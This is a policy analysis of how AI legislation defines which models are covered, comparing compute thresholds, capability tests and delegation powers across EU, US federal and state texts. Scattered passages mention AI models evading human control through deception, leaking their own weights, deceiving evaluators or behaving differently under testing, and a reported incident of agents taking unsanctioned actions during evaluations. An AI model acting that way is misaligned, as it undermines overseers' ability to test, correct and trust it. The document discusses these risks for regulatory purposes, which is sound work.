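| Capability | Closer to the risk | Hard to measure, and unknown until the model exists |
| Risk | Could leave out powerful models that are demonstrably safe | Even harder to measure than capability |
| Unfamiliarity | Models drop out once regulators understand them | Needs a proxy or a regulator's judgement |
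| Number and type of users | Indicates how far some harms could spread | Too little information to use alone |

The idea of regulating what is unfamiliar comes from American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new until it is on an official list. The researchers think the threshold of 10^26 operations partly served the same purpose in 2023, because the most capable models then had used half that or less.

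Writing for themselves rather than for the Institute, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) suggested four criteria for choosing a test of whether a law applies, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*. A good test tracks the risk, is hard to evade, lets companies know in advance whether the law covers them, and stays accurate or is easy to update. Tests based on compute are harder to evade and clearer in advance, while tests based on capability track the risk better and stay accurate longer. Like Heim and Koessler in 2024, they recommended compute as a first filter, with capability tests as a complement.

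### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained both kinds of test. It described a "dual-use foundation model" as one that developers had trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, and that worked in many contexts and had at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

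- making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met this description even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

The order did not explain how to measure "high levels of performance", so a company could not have been sure whether it had to report. It left the technical conditions to the Commerce Department and, until those were written, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which SB 1047 later borrowed, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For general-purpose models, the 10^26 threshold was the only test. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that also used 10^26 operations, but never finished it.

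President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The definition had little to do with the decision. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders the same day.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), which a group of senators proposed that December, combined the two kinds of test. It would have covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and were either broadly capable or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear materials or hacking. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have had to test whether it added to what a person could do without it, and a new federal office could have blocked a model that remained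 too dangerous. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

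The compute threshold probably helped the EU's AI Act to pass. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. The next month, negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the few above the threshold.

Article 52 lets a provider contest the presumption:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends.
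2. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category.

Uncertainty in capability testing therefore works against the provider, which must produce good enough evidence to get out of the category. A company with a large but mediocre model might do so by showing that the model trails the leading ones by a wide margin.

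The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers seven criteria, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the size of its training data and how many people use it. Another criterion is reach in the EU market, which is presumed once a model has 10,000 registered business users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

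The Commission's power to designate models could apply to one like DeepSeek's R1, which is below both the European and American thresholds. The American state laws have no equivalent. Designation makes the European rules less predictable, because a small developer cannot tell from its own records whether the Commission will designate its model.

The European test's capability criterion gets harder to meet every year because the most advanced models keep improving, but its computing threshold stays at 10^25 operations unless the Commission amends it. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025. A growing share of the models presumed to meet the capability criterion will not be among the most advanced, and their providers will have to rely on an exemption that the act describes as exceptional.

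### American attempts in 2026

California's legislature dropped the term "dangerous capability" from SB 53 in 2025, but federal proposals returned to tests of ability the next summer. U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Commerce would have to give particular weight to whether a model might evade human oversight, leak its own weights, enable major cyberattacks, speed up AI research or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Developers of covered models would have seven days to report such behaviour or abilities, with fines of up to $2 million a day.

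As with Canada's AIDA, companies could not tell from the bill alone whether they were covered. But Moran's bill sets a deadline and specifies what the Commerce Department should look for, and the words "or other" would let the department use a compute threshold instead if capability proved too hard to measure.

Two gaps remain. Suppose a developer discovers that a model it had thought harmless can break into hospital networks. If Commerce's rule covers every model with that ability, the discovery brings the model under the law and the developer has to report it. If the rule relies on an operation count that the model does not reach, the developer doesn't have to report anything, although the government would most want to hear about this kind of discovery. The bill also makes people who fine-tune a model responsible for it, but only if the model was already covered. Someone who makes a harmless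 model dangerous might escape responsibility, unless a court treated fine-tuning as a way of "training" a covered model. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed the bill as awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with Moran as its only sponsor.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) keeps the 2023 order's language about performance at dangerous tasks but drops the parameter count and has no compute threshold. It also drops the word "easily." The order covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, while the bill covers those that "could be modified" to perform them, which could describe nearly any language model given enough further training.

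A new board would develop the tests, but the bill's requirements would apply even before the tests were ready. A provider would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model 21 days before release or risk a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Providers could contest the need to register a model, but that would help only those who had already guessed that the model might be covered.

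President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which it told agencies to develop. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

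Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to it, but also prevents them from predicting the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the lack of a public definition and the NSA's double role in setting and applying the standard, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposed that independent, federally funded research centres assess the tests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies. Such secrecy would be unacceptable in a law with fines, but it matters less in a voluntary programme, as long as companies really are free to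 decline.

The table applies these texts to an invented general-purpose model that took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and is unusually good at hacking.

| Text | Role of training compute | Who judges what a model can do | Is the small hacking model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, interim test | The only test | Nobody | No |
| Senate bill of December 2024 | Necessary | The developer and a federal office, once the model is covered | No |
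| EU AI Act | Creates a presumption | The provider, then the Commission | Only if it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Optional | Commerce sets the thresholds | Depends on Commerce |
| Warner's bill | None | The provider, later with a board's tests | Probably |
| 2026 executive order | None mentioned | The NSA director | If it passes the secret threshold and its developer takes part |

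### Twenty jurisdictions, few capability tests

Outside the United States, legislators seldom define AI by what it can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The team chose them for regional spread and for the languages it could cover, so the paper's percentages describe only these twenty.

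The team searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for laws, bills, guidance and strategies published by 30 July 2026. It included texts that defined their subject as general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, and texts with provisions on risks particular to such models. Any provision on loss of control or on help with weapons of mass destruction automatically counted as addressing such risks. The team excluded military texts and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

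Of the 101 texts that qualified, 59 (58%) had rules on general-purpose AI but did not define it. The rest contained 52 definitions. Just over two-thirds of these listed types of content and did not mention the ability to perform many tasks. Eighteen defined generative AI only by what it produces.

Defining AI by what it can generate suits a rule on labelling fake videos, where the output is the problem. This definition cannot single out dangerous models, because an app that writes birthday cards and a model that can plan a cyberattack both generate text.

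Only the EU and South Korea combined a description with a capability trigger and a power to designate models. The study counts a training-compute threshold as a capability trigger, so even this count of two overstates how many legislatures test what models can do.

Schwab and colleagues see a mismatch between precision and legal force, since only five of the twenty binding texts define the class of models. But the 58% is not a count of defective laws, because many binding rules belong to older legal regimes that already specify whom they bind. Brazil's electoral court can forbid people to distribute fake campaign videos without defining the model that made them. The missing definition becomes a problem when a government wants to put a duty on the developer. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

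### Whether evaluations can bear legal weight

Critics of capability-based laws say that the tests are too unsettled to decide who has legal duties. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and warn that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to give a very broad range rather than a clear cutoff. A model might also behave differently during testing. Moran's bill makes attempts to "deceive evaluators" reportable, but a model that deceives its evaluators might never reach the threshold that triggers the duty to report.

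Testing can also be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 disclosure by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action. Requiring such tests on every model just to find out which ones a law covers would create more opportunities for these events.

Using training compute to limit which models need testing can reduce the problem. Weil and colleagues responded to the objection that developers can now improve results by running a model for longer instead of training it more. They argued that a model with more training compute still tends to do better for the same running time, but conceded that distilled models are a serious obstacle.

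The filter therefore limits testing to developers who can afford it, but like SB 1047, it misses the small hacking model in the table. The EU's power to designate individual models is a reasonable way to cover that gap, because the Commission can act on evidence about one model without making every small developer run tests.

How good a test has to be also depends on the consequences of failing it. Raman and colleagues advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety, so some harmless models will exceed them. Under Moran's bill, the developers of those models would have unnecessary reporting duties. The Senate bill of 2024 would have let an office block a release based on an evaluation, so a wrong result could have kept a harmless product off the market. An uncertain test is easier to defend as grounds for requiring a report or a second test than as grounds for a ban.

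## Testing a draft definition and providing for change

Several of the drafting faults in these bills were easy to find. Canada's industry department could have checked whether its list of high-impact uses covered a pizza delivery app before it sent the list to Parliament. The American export office could have checked whether its draft rule allowed a researcher to email a company about a flaw in the company's router. Sponsors often learned of such cases from opponents, in public, after committing to the wording.

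### Asking people to classify examples

The simplest test is to give the draft to people who did not write it, along with a list of real products, and ask which products it covers. If they disagree about a product, the drafter has found a word that needs clarifying.

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar exercise from 2019, in which 98 AI researchers rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that each of six technologies was based on AI. The survey gave no definition, so the answers show what experts understand by the term alone.

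| Technology | Researchers who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Software that reads vehicle number plates | 80% |
| Software that matches faces against police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

They disagreed sharply only about the Roomba. A drafter who got this result would have to decide whether the law should cover robot vacuum cleaners and then say so.

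Although the researchers agreed that number-plate readers are AI, earlier work by members of the same team had found that city employees did not regard them or the booking-photo software as AI. An official told to list a city's AI systems might therefore have left out two products that most experts would include. The people who test a draft definition should include those who will have to apply the law.

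In a second survey, 86 researchers chose between kinds of definition from a standard textbook, which sorts them by whether they compare machines with people or with an ideal of correct reasoning and effective action. About two-thirds preferred definitions based on the ideal, under which a machine counts as AI if it does its task well, whether or not it works as a person would. Krafft and colleagues then read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and campaign groups. Most of the definitions in them (57%) compared AI with human thought or behaviour, and 15 of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

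Krafft and colleagues concluded that definitions comparing AI with humans suit imagined future machines better than software already in use, so policy built on them may overlook present harms. Their evidence is limited because the researchers they surveyed were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, and the policy documents they studied were largely ethical guidelines, whose writers had less reason than a legislature to be exact. A comparison with people can also be the right test when the likeness itself causes the harm. Canada's Bill C-34, for example, covers chatbots that give "human-like" responses and could simulate a friendship.

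The habit has survived in legislation. The June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) provides that AI "includes" any of four kinds of system. One is a system "designed to think or act like a human", and another is hardware or software that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or physical action. A Roomba probably meets the second description, and so does a dishwasher if the text is read literally. The breadth would have done little harm to AI developers, because their duties depended on the number of operations. Seven weeks later the FRONTIER Act replaced this list with a definition already in federal law.

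### Counting what the line will cover

A definition can sort today's products correctly and still cover many times as many in three years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast this would happen to laws based on training compute. Their method has four steps:

1. They projected the total computing used for AI. It had grown 6.3-fold a year in the historical data, and another forecaster expected 3.4-fold growth. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which makes about 4.1-fold.
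2. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of that total on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.
3. They divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.
4. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain assumptions, such as the share that the largest model takes.

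The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that held 90% of the results.

| End of | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

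In April 2025, outside estimates put the counts at about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, almost exactly on track for the forecast's medians for that December. The forecast's ranges also contained the counts for 2020 to 2023, but that is a weaker check because Kumar and Manning had fitted their assumptions to data from those years.

The 2026 figures of 77 and 24 are harder to check, because many developers do not publish their training compute and any count has to rely on outsiders' estimates. A second projection is at least broadly consistent with them. An article on JD Supra, which carries law firms' briefings, cites an analysis that expected around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

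The forecast counts models, but SB 53 and the federal bills impose duties on companies. A regulator's workload depends on both, because a developer with five frontier models needs one safety plan but five release reports. Kumar and Manning warn that no single law will apply to every model in their totals, since some developers release theirs only in other countries. However, their data include only notable models, so the medians are probably too low.

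If the number of covered models grows like this, the legislature can give the regulator more staff, reduce the duties for less risky models, or raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A law that applied to every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, which a small office could plan for.

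A moving line can exclude a model whose abilities have not changed. Suppose the largest model took 10^27 operations to train, and the law covers a new model that took 2 × 10^26. If a competitor then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the line rises to a tenth of that, 5 × 10^26, and the smaller model is no longer covered. Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which is often secret. A moving line suits a legislature that chose compute to identify the newest models, but not one that wants to identify any model that could help build a weapon.

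### Looking for ways around the line

A threshold based on the number of computing operations measures only one input to a model, so a developer who gets the same ability from another input can stay below it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compared how the 2023 executive order, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 treated several methods of doing this. Developers mostly use these methods to save money, so a law can fail to cover capable models even if nobody is trying to evade it.

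The easiest gap to close is the failure to count computing done after the first training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later trains it further with 3 × 10^25, bringing the total above 10^26. SB 1047 would not have covered the result, because it counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above that level. The EU's act counts "cumulative" computation, and a recital names fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. In the text on Counsel Stack, SB 53 counts the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's amended act and both federal texts have nearly the same words.

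SB 53 counts computing used to change "a preceding foundation model", while the June draft counts only computing used to change "such model". This small difference could matter because developers can enlarge an old model by adding untrained parts, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the computing needed to train a model of that size from scratch. Under the June wording, a developer could argue that the enlarged model was a new one and that its count started from zero.

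Pistillo and Villalobos propose ignoring further training until it adds up to 15% of the original compute, because published results on how models improve with scale suggest that about 14.4% is the smallest increase that detectably improves a model's general performance. They aim to exempt ordinary customising, which is so common that one popular site alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. The proposal is harmless for calculating total compute, since it raises the threshold to 1.15 × 10^26 at most. But it would be a poor way to decide when a modified model has become dangerous, because average performance is a weak guide to any particular ability. The paper itself cites a method that greatly improved some results with less than 1% of the original compute.

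Distillation, training a new model on an existing one's outputs, is harder to write into a law. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it and similar techniques can cut the computing needed by up to ten times. They suggest either covering every model trained on the outputs of a model above the computing threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first option would cover a graduate student who trains a toy system on a chatbot's answers, so it needs a minimum cost, as New York's first text had.

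New York's wording had another weakness. The bill as introduced defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that used a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, according to the New York State Senate. Pistillo and Villalobos describe related methods that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and some of these produce a model that is better than its teacher. Such methods might fall outside all three parts of the definition. The GMO directive had the same problem, since new techniques can fall outside a list of existing ones. A definition based on the source of the training material, such as "a model trained substantially on the outputs of a frontier model", would probably last longer. People would still argue over "substantially", because many developers now use some text written by older models.

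Developers can also use more computing after training, by letting a model work longer on each answer. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute, after which the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and programming. They recommend adding the equivalent to the count, so that a model trained with 10^24 operations and run this way would be treated as one of 10^26. It is hard to see how a developer could comply, because customers often decide how long a model runs and the total might change with each of them. They also point out that long answers are expensive, which limits how widely anyone can offer them, but expense matters less to someone who needs only one dangerous answer. No wording about training solves this, and the EU's power to designate a particular model seems the better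 tool.

Splitting a training run among several companies or data centres makes it harder to prove that a definition applies, as well as harder to word the definition. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that existing rules rely on compute figures reported by developers, which no regulator can independently check. A cloud company sees only what its own customers do. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the customer isn't trying to hide it, but is less accurate when the training is spread across providers.

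Wording can at least settle who counts as one developer. SB 1047 did this thoroughly. In the text published as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "person" included a group "acting in concert", and courts could disregard a corporate structure set up to limit or avoid liability. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, but does not clearly add up their computing power. Its definition of a frontier developer, quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, depends on whether "the person" has used enough computing power, so two sister companies that each did part of the work might both fall outside it.

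Both federal texts appear to contain a drafting error on this point. They define an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another entity, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Read literally, this leaves out the most common case, in which a parent owns its subsidiary directly. A technology group with billions in revenue could then put its AI work in a subsidiary that sells very little, and the group's revenue would not count towards the thresholds. A court would probably read the clause more sensibly, but testing the definition on one invented company would have exposed the problem.

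### Two developers under five texts

Invented companies test a draft definition best when they fall close to one of its limits. For example, Developer A has no revenue but has spent $1.5 billion of investors' money on AI over the past three years, including $250 million on a general-purpose model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Developer B has revenue of $2 billion a year. It has just spent $8 million training a new model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 operations, on much cheaper chips than A's. The training data was largely the outputs of a rival's frontier model. Developer B had already spent $150 million training models of its own.

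A is easy to classify because the text of each law gives a definite answer. B is harder, because the answer under all five texts depends on how B divided the $150 million, which is missing from the description. Under the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, for example, the new model counts as a frontier model because B distilled it for more than $5 million. But B has duties only if it is a "large developer", and only its spending on *frontier* models counts towards the $100 million test for that, according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton.

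The table therefore shows B twice, once with the $150 million spent on a single model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and once with it spent on three models, each below 10^26.

| Text | Developer A | B, after one large earlier model | B, after three smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | Covered | Earlier model covered, new one not | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Covered | Both models covered | No duties, though the new model is a "frontier model" |
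| SB 53, as enacted | Light duties | Full duties, but not for the new model | Not covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered | Full duties, but not for the new model | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Light duties | Light duties, but not for the new model | Not covered |

B's new model is subject to duties in only one of these cases, and New York has since repealed the clause that imposed them. If distillation cut B's computation by the full factor of ten, the new model could match one trained from scratch with 5 × 10^26 operations. B in the last column could then own a model as capable as A's and have no duties under any of the five texts.

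Changing one fact in the example also helps test a definition. Suppose A signs its first customer, for $60 million. Under SB 53, its duties stay the same. Under the June draft, A goes from no duties to light ones the following year. Under the FRONTIER Act, it moves up to the middle tier because it now has more than $50 million in revenue as well as more than $1 billion in spending. A's model is no more dangerous than before the sale. A sponsor embarrassed by that result can remove the revenue condition before an opponent points it out.

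If the price of computing instead halves, B's new model costs $4 million. It then falls below New York's $5 million floor and is no longer a frontier model, even for the version of B that the RAISE Act covered. Drafters need to forecast how dollar tests will apply over time, just as they do for counts of operations.

### Who may move the line

No test will find every problem, and even a well-chosen number becomes outdated, as the key-length limits of the 1990s did. Legislators can revise the number themselves or let someone else do so. The American bills that share the threshold of 10^26 operations differ widely on who can revise it.

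SB 1047 delegated the most power to change its definition. From 2027, a state agency would have had to reset the bill's two thresholds for computing operations every year, one for new models and one for fine-tuned models, so that the law applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. Each change would have needed approval from a new nine-member board, with seats reserved for the AI industry, developers of open models, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force, so the law would still have had a working definition, whereas Canada's AIDA might have had none until officials wrote one.

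This design risks instability. Training a large model takes months of planning, and a developer could start below the threshold and finish above it if the threshold changed in the meantime. A board that regulates the industry and has an industry seat is also an obvious target for lobbying to widen or narrow the definition. The agency could not change the dollar test, which would at least have kept developers of cheaper models outside the definition.

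California's legislators kept the power to change SB 53's definition themselves. An intermediate version of the bill let the attorney general adjust it by regulation, but the drafters removed that provision to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes.

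Those are good criteria, and other drafters could use them as a checklist. They favour compute over capability, although compute does not do well on outside verification either, because, as Ansari points out, the figures are self-reported. The list omits risk. The department must keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", whereas SB 1047's agency had to aim at models that could cause critical harm. As training runs grow, a department that followed SB 53 faithfully would recommend a higher compute threshold, even if models at the old threshold had become more dangerous. The legislature could also ignore the department's reports.

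The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security raise the numbers by regulation but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for the decision. In the forecast, raising the operation count to 10^27 would cut the median number of covered models at the end of 2028 from 81 to 27.

This power contains a contradiction. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the operations threshold, but the official may only raise it. A later official could not undo a mistaken increase, because restoring the old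 number would be a reduction. This limit reassures small companies that no regulator will extend the law to them, but it also keeps models like B's outside the law until Congress passes another act.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in their 2025 bill for a federal evaluation programme, which would require Congress to approve any change to the definition. Elected members would be accountable for the law's scope, and no agency could quietly widen or narrow it. But Congress passed none of the frontier AI bills introduced in 2025 or 2026, and changes to the definition would also have to pass both chambers.

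Under all these designs, the number stays the same unless someone acts. Under the EU's 2026 regulation on gene-edited plants, by contrast, changes that the Commission proposes take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months. An American drafter could not copy this exactly, but could let an agency's change stand unless Congress cancelled it, as Congress cancelled the Treasury's broker rule in 2025. The better default depends on the duties the number triggers. An agency can safely be allowed to change the number on its own if it triggers only a published report, but probably not if it triggers a ban on release.

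Unlike SB 1047, the FRONTIER Act protects developers from sudden changes by requiring at least 180 days between the publication of a new threshold and its taking effect. The new threshold also applies only to obligations that arise later. Because the Act's thresholds can only rise, the delay just postpones relief for companies that the new threshold would exempt. These protections would be more useful in a law that let the agency lower the threshold, because a developer halfway through a training run would need the warning.
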